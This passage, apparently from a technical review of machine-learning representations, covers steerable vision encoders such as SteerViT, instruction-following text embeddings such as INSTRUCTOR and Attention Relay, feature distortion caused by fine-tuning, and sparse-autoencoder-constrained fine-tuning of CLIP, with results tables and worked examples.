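| SAM 3 (locates described objects) | 93.3 | 28.3 |
| SteerViT | 96.0 | 47.7 |

For CLIP and SigLIP, the researchers added the request's vector to each image's finished vector. This has almost no effect because it shifts all the images the same way. The multimodal language models respond to the request, but less strongly than SteerViT, and they use billions of parameters.

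This test favours systems that detect whether an object is present, and SteerViT was trained on a similar task. When the photographs were unaltered and the right one had to match both the scene and the object, SteerViT found it in 25.4% of cases, which is still better than DINOv2 (9.6%) and a method built for the task (18.7%).

SAM 3 is almost as steerable as SteerViT, but its features do poorly on general tasks. The researchers measured general quality with linear probes on pictures of dogs, birds and cars, and by outlining objects. SteerViT scored 87.7% on the probes, against 89.0% for DINOv2, and led 55.4 to 53.7 in outlining, although its request named the object to outline. Users can weaken the steering after training by scaling down α. At 60% of its learned value, general quality was slightly above DINOv2's and steerability was still high. At zero, the encoder is DINOv2 again, so no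 generality is permanently lost. But each new request requires encoding every picture again.

A vague request can remove useful detail from a representation. In a test of recognising one particular object, such as the user's own mug, DINOv2 scored 29.6. SteerViT scored 27.9 when the request was just "mug", probably because this made the representations of all mugs more alike, as a coarse label would. It scored 58.1 with a detailed description of the object. DINOv2 models fine-tuned for each object scored 48.0, though they had no such description. Adding the text inside the encoder mattered most for recognising individual objects. A version that added it after the last block still reached 93.3% in the scene test but only 36.6 on individual objects.

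The request is easy to read, and maps of the encoder's attention show roughly where it takes effect, but the components of the steered vector still have no names. For example, a user can group pictures by "eye", which moves pictures of people closer to pictures of animals, without learning which numbers in the vector changed or why.

### Text embeddings that follow instructions

Language researchers had tried the same idea earlier. The vector for the question "Who sings the song 'Love Story'?" should be close to the vector for its answer when the user wants an answer, but close to those of rephrased versions when the user wants to find duplicates. No single vector is ideal for both. In *One Embedder, Any Task*, Su, Shi and colleagues (2022) therefore put an instruction before each text and encoded the two together. They trained their model, INSTRUCTOR, contrastively on 330 datasets with written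 instructions and tested it on 70, including 66 that were not used in training.

INSTRUCTOR averaged 58.4, compared with 55.1 for the model it started from and 56.5 for the previous best, which had 14 times as many parameters. Almost none of the gain came from retrieval, for which the original model had already been specialised. Classification improved from 67.1 to 73.9. Without the instructions, combining datasets that match similar texts with datasets that match questions to answers made the model worse, presumably because the two kinds of data require the same question to be represented in opposite ways.

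Later tests suggest that many models of this type follow instructions only weakly. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) studied eight recent ones in *Your Prompt Should Do More*. They asked each model to find the answer to a question or the translation of a sentence, and added a paraphrase of the query to the candidates. A model that follows the instruction should rank the answer or translation above the paraphrase. Adding paraphrases reduced the share of questions for which Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B ranked the right passage first from 72.4% to 1.4%, and reduced its translation accuracy from 84.4% to 10.2%. Only two models kept nearly all their accuracy in translation, and none did on science questions.

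This weakness doesn't show up on standard benchmarks because their candidates rarely include texts that are similar to the query but of the wrong kind. Training rarely includes them either. When Myntti and colleagues fine-tuned the model with paraphrases as wrong answers, its accuracy with paraphrases among the candidates rose to 47.0% for questions and 56.9% for translations. Its accuracy without them fell by less than two points.

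Luo and Chatziafratis (2026), in *Lend Me Your Eyes*, make existing text encoders follow instructions without any training. Their method, Attention Relay, gives a text and then a question to a separate language model. Just before the model answers, it pays more attention to some words of the text than to others. The method turns this attention into a weight for each word and passes the weights to the encoder, which never receives the question. If the encoder normally averages its word vectors uᵢ, it now computes

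embedding = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1.

In a simplified example, one word of a news article carries its topic and another its country, and each is stored as +1 or −1 in its own component. With equal weights of 0.5, an article about business in Japan is at distance 1 from both an article about business in France and one about sport in Japan. If the question is about the country, the weights might become 0.2 for the topic and 0.8 for the country. The article about business in Japan is then at distance 1.6 from the French article and 0.4 from the one about sport in Japan, so the articles group by country. A linear probe could read both properties with either set of weights, since it can rescale each component.

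In the experiments, probes identified the country of *New York Times* articles with 94–96% accuracy from the original embeddings, and Attention Relay changed this by less than a point. But it raised a score for clustering by country by 15 to 27 points. The country was already explicit for a linear decoder, and the question made it dominate the distances between texts. Attention Relay also raised probe accuracy by 3 to 11 points on short sentences with several names, where averaging had diluted the relevant name.

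Attention Relay can select information the encoder already represents, but it can't add any. If an article mentions only a city, and the encoder doesn't represent which country the city is in, new weights won't supply the country. Encoders with Attention Relay also followed instructions less reliably than Qwen3-Embedding, which was trained with them. On a scale from 100 for ignoring the question to 200 for always following it, Qwen3-Embedding scored 190.0, and the best of five encoders with Attention Relay scored 157.8.

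Attention Relay is easier to inspect than the other methods because its weights apply to words. Attention doesn't always explain a model's output, so Luo and Chatziafratis tested whether the highly weighted words matter. Removing the 10% of words with the highest weights eliminated most of the gain, whereas removing a random 10% eliminated at most a quarter of it. However, the vector Attention Relay produces is as unreadable as before.

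Embedding models that follow instructions also can't compute features once and reuse them for every task. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) points out that INSTRUCTOR and a similar model must re-encode a whole collection for each new instruction, and proposes transforming the existing embeddings instead.

### Why fine-tuning can distort good features

Fine-tuning usually gives the best accuracy on data like the training data, and it evens out many differences between pretraining objectives. But Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fine-tuning can do worse than a linear probe when the test data differ from the training data.

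A small example shows why. Suppose every input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is their sum. The pretrained encoder computes b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so its output is already correct. A final weight v multiplies that output. In all the training data, x₂ is zero.

A linear probe keeps the encoder fixed and learns v = 1, which gives the correct output for every input. Fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together until v·b₁ = 1. It never changes b₂, because x₂ is zero in every training example. With very small training steps, it ends at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. The network then fits every training example, but it outputs 0.79 instead of 1 for the input (0, 1). Fine-tuning has changed the encoder in one direction but not the other, which Kumar and colleagues call feature distortion.

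They prove that in linear networks of this kind, fine-tuning from a random final layer produces errors on such new inputs throughout training, even if the pretrained features are perfect, so stopping early doesn't solve the problem. They propose fitting a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole network from there. In the example, the second step would start at v = 1 with no error left to correct, so the encoder wouldn't change.

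The researchers tested this on ten distribution shifts, using networks pretrained with MoCo-v2, CLIP and a related method. The table shows percentage accuracy on five of the shifts, along with the averages.

| Training data | Test data | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Some kinds of each animal | Other kinds of the same animals | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
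| Satellite images of North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes from another collection | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | New images collected in the same way | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Average of ten changes | | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Average without a change | | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |

The two-step method had the best average both with and without a change of data. Fine-tuning alone beat the probe when the new data closely resembled the old or when the pretrained features were poor. With an older encoder, fine-tuning alone reached 71% on the new kinds of animals, compared with 66% for the probe.

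Measurements of the features partly support the explanation. On the animal images, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds by an average of 0.0188 and those of new kinds by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. The two-step method moved both by about 0.001, which is clearer evidence that it protects the encoder.

Later results on the two-step method are mixed. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) adapts a shared model to participants who keep their own data, and found that the two-step method distorted features less than the alternatives and consistently outperformed them. But *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) found it generally ineffective for large vision transformers with little target data, where updating the full model often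 reduced accuracy. Kumar and colleagues used training sets of at least 20,000 images, so the method may need more data than many users have.

### Does fine-tuning make features easier to read?

Fine-tuning can also invalidate what people have learned about an encoder. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) trained a dictionary on CLIP's image features and applied it to fine-tuned versions of the same encoder. The table shows the similarity of each version's features to the original ones (CKA), the share of their variance that the dictionary did not reproduce, and the share of the original dictionary features that remained.

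| Version | CKA | Variance not reproduced | Dictionary features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 22% | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 128% | 19% |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 0.83 | 65% | 43% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the features | 1.00 | 23% | 67% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the dictionary's reconstructions were worse than none at all, so the names people had given its entries would no longer be reliable. Some of the 81% of concepts that seemed to have disappeared might still exist in other directions, where a new dictionary could find them. But the features did more than rotate, because a rotation alone would have left CKA at 1.

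Morelli and colleagues propose penalizing changes that can't be expressed with the dictionary, as well as activating entries that were inactive for the same image before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then mostly has to strengthen or weaken existing concepts. To tell a fire truck from a pickup truck, for example, it can give more weight to "ladder" and less to "red paint". The dictionary is only needed during training. The method matched or beat the best existing methods on ImageNet and modified versions of it.

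The simpler penalty on all feature changes recovered most of the robustness, so the dictionary's main advantage is that people can follow what fine-tuning changes. Staying close to the original encoder may not always be enough to improve robustness. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that limiting changes to the weights, features or outputs improved it only for some architectures. The accuracy of a readable account of the changes also depends on the dictionary's names, which can mislead, as the "living rooms" entry did.
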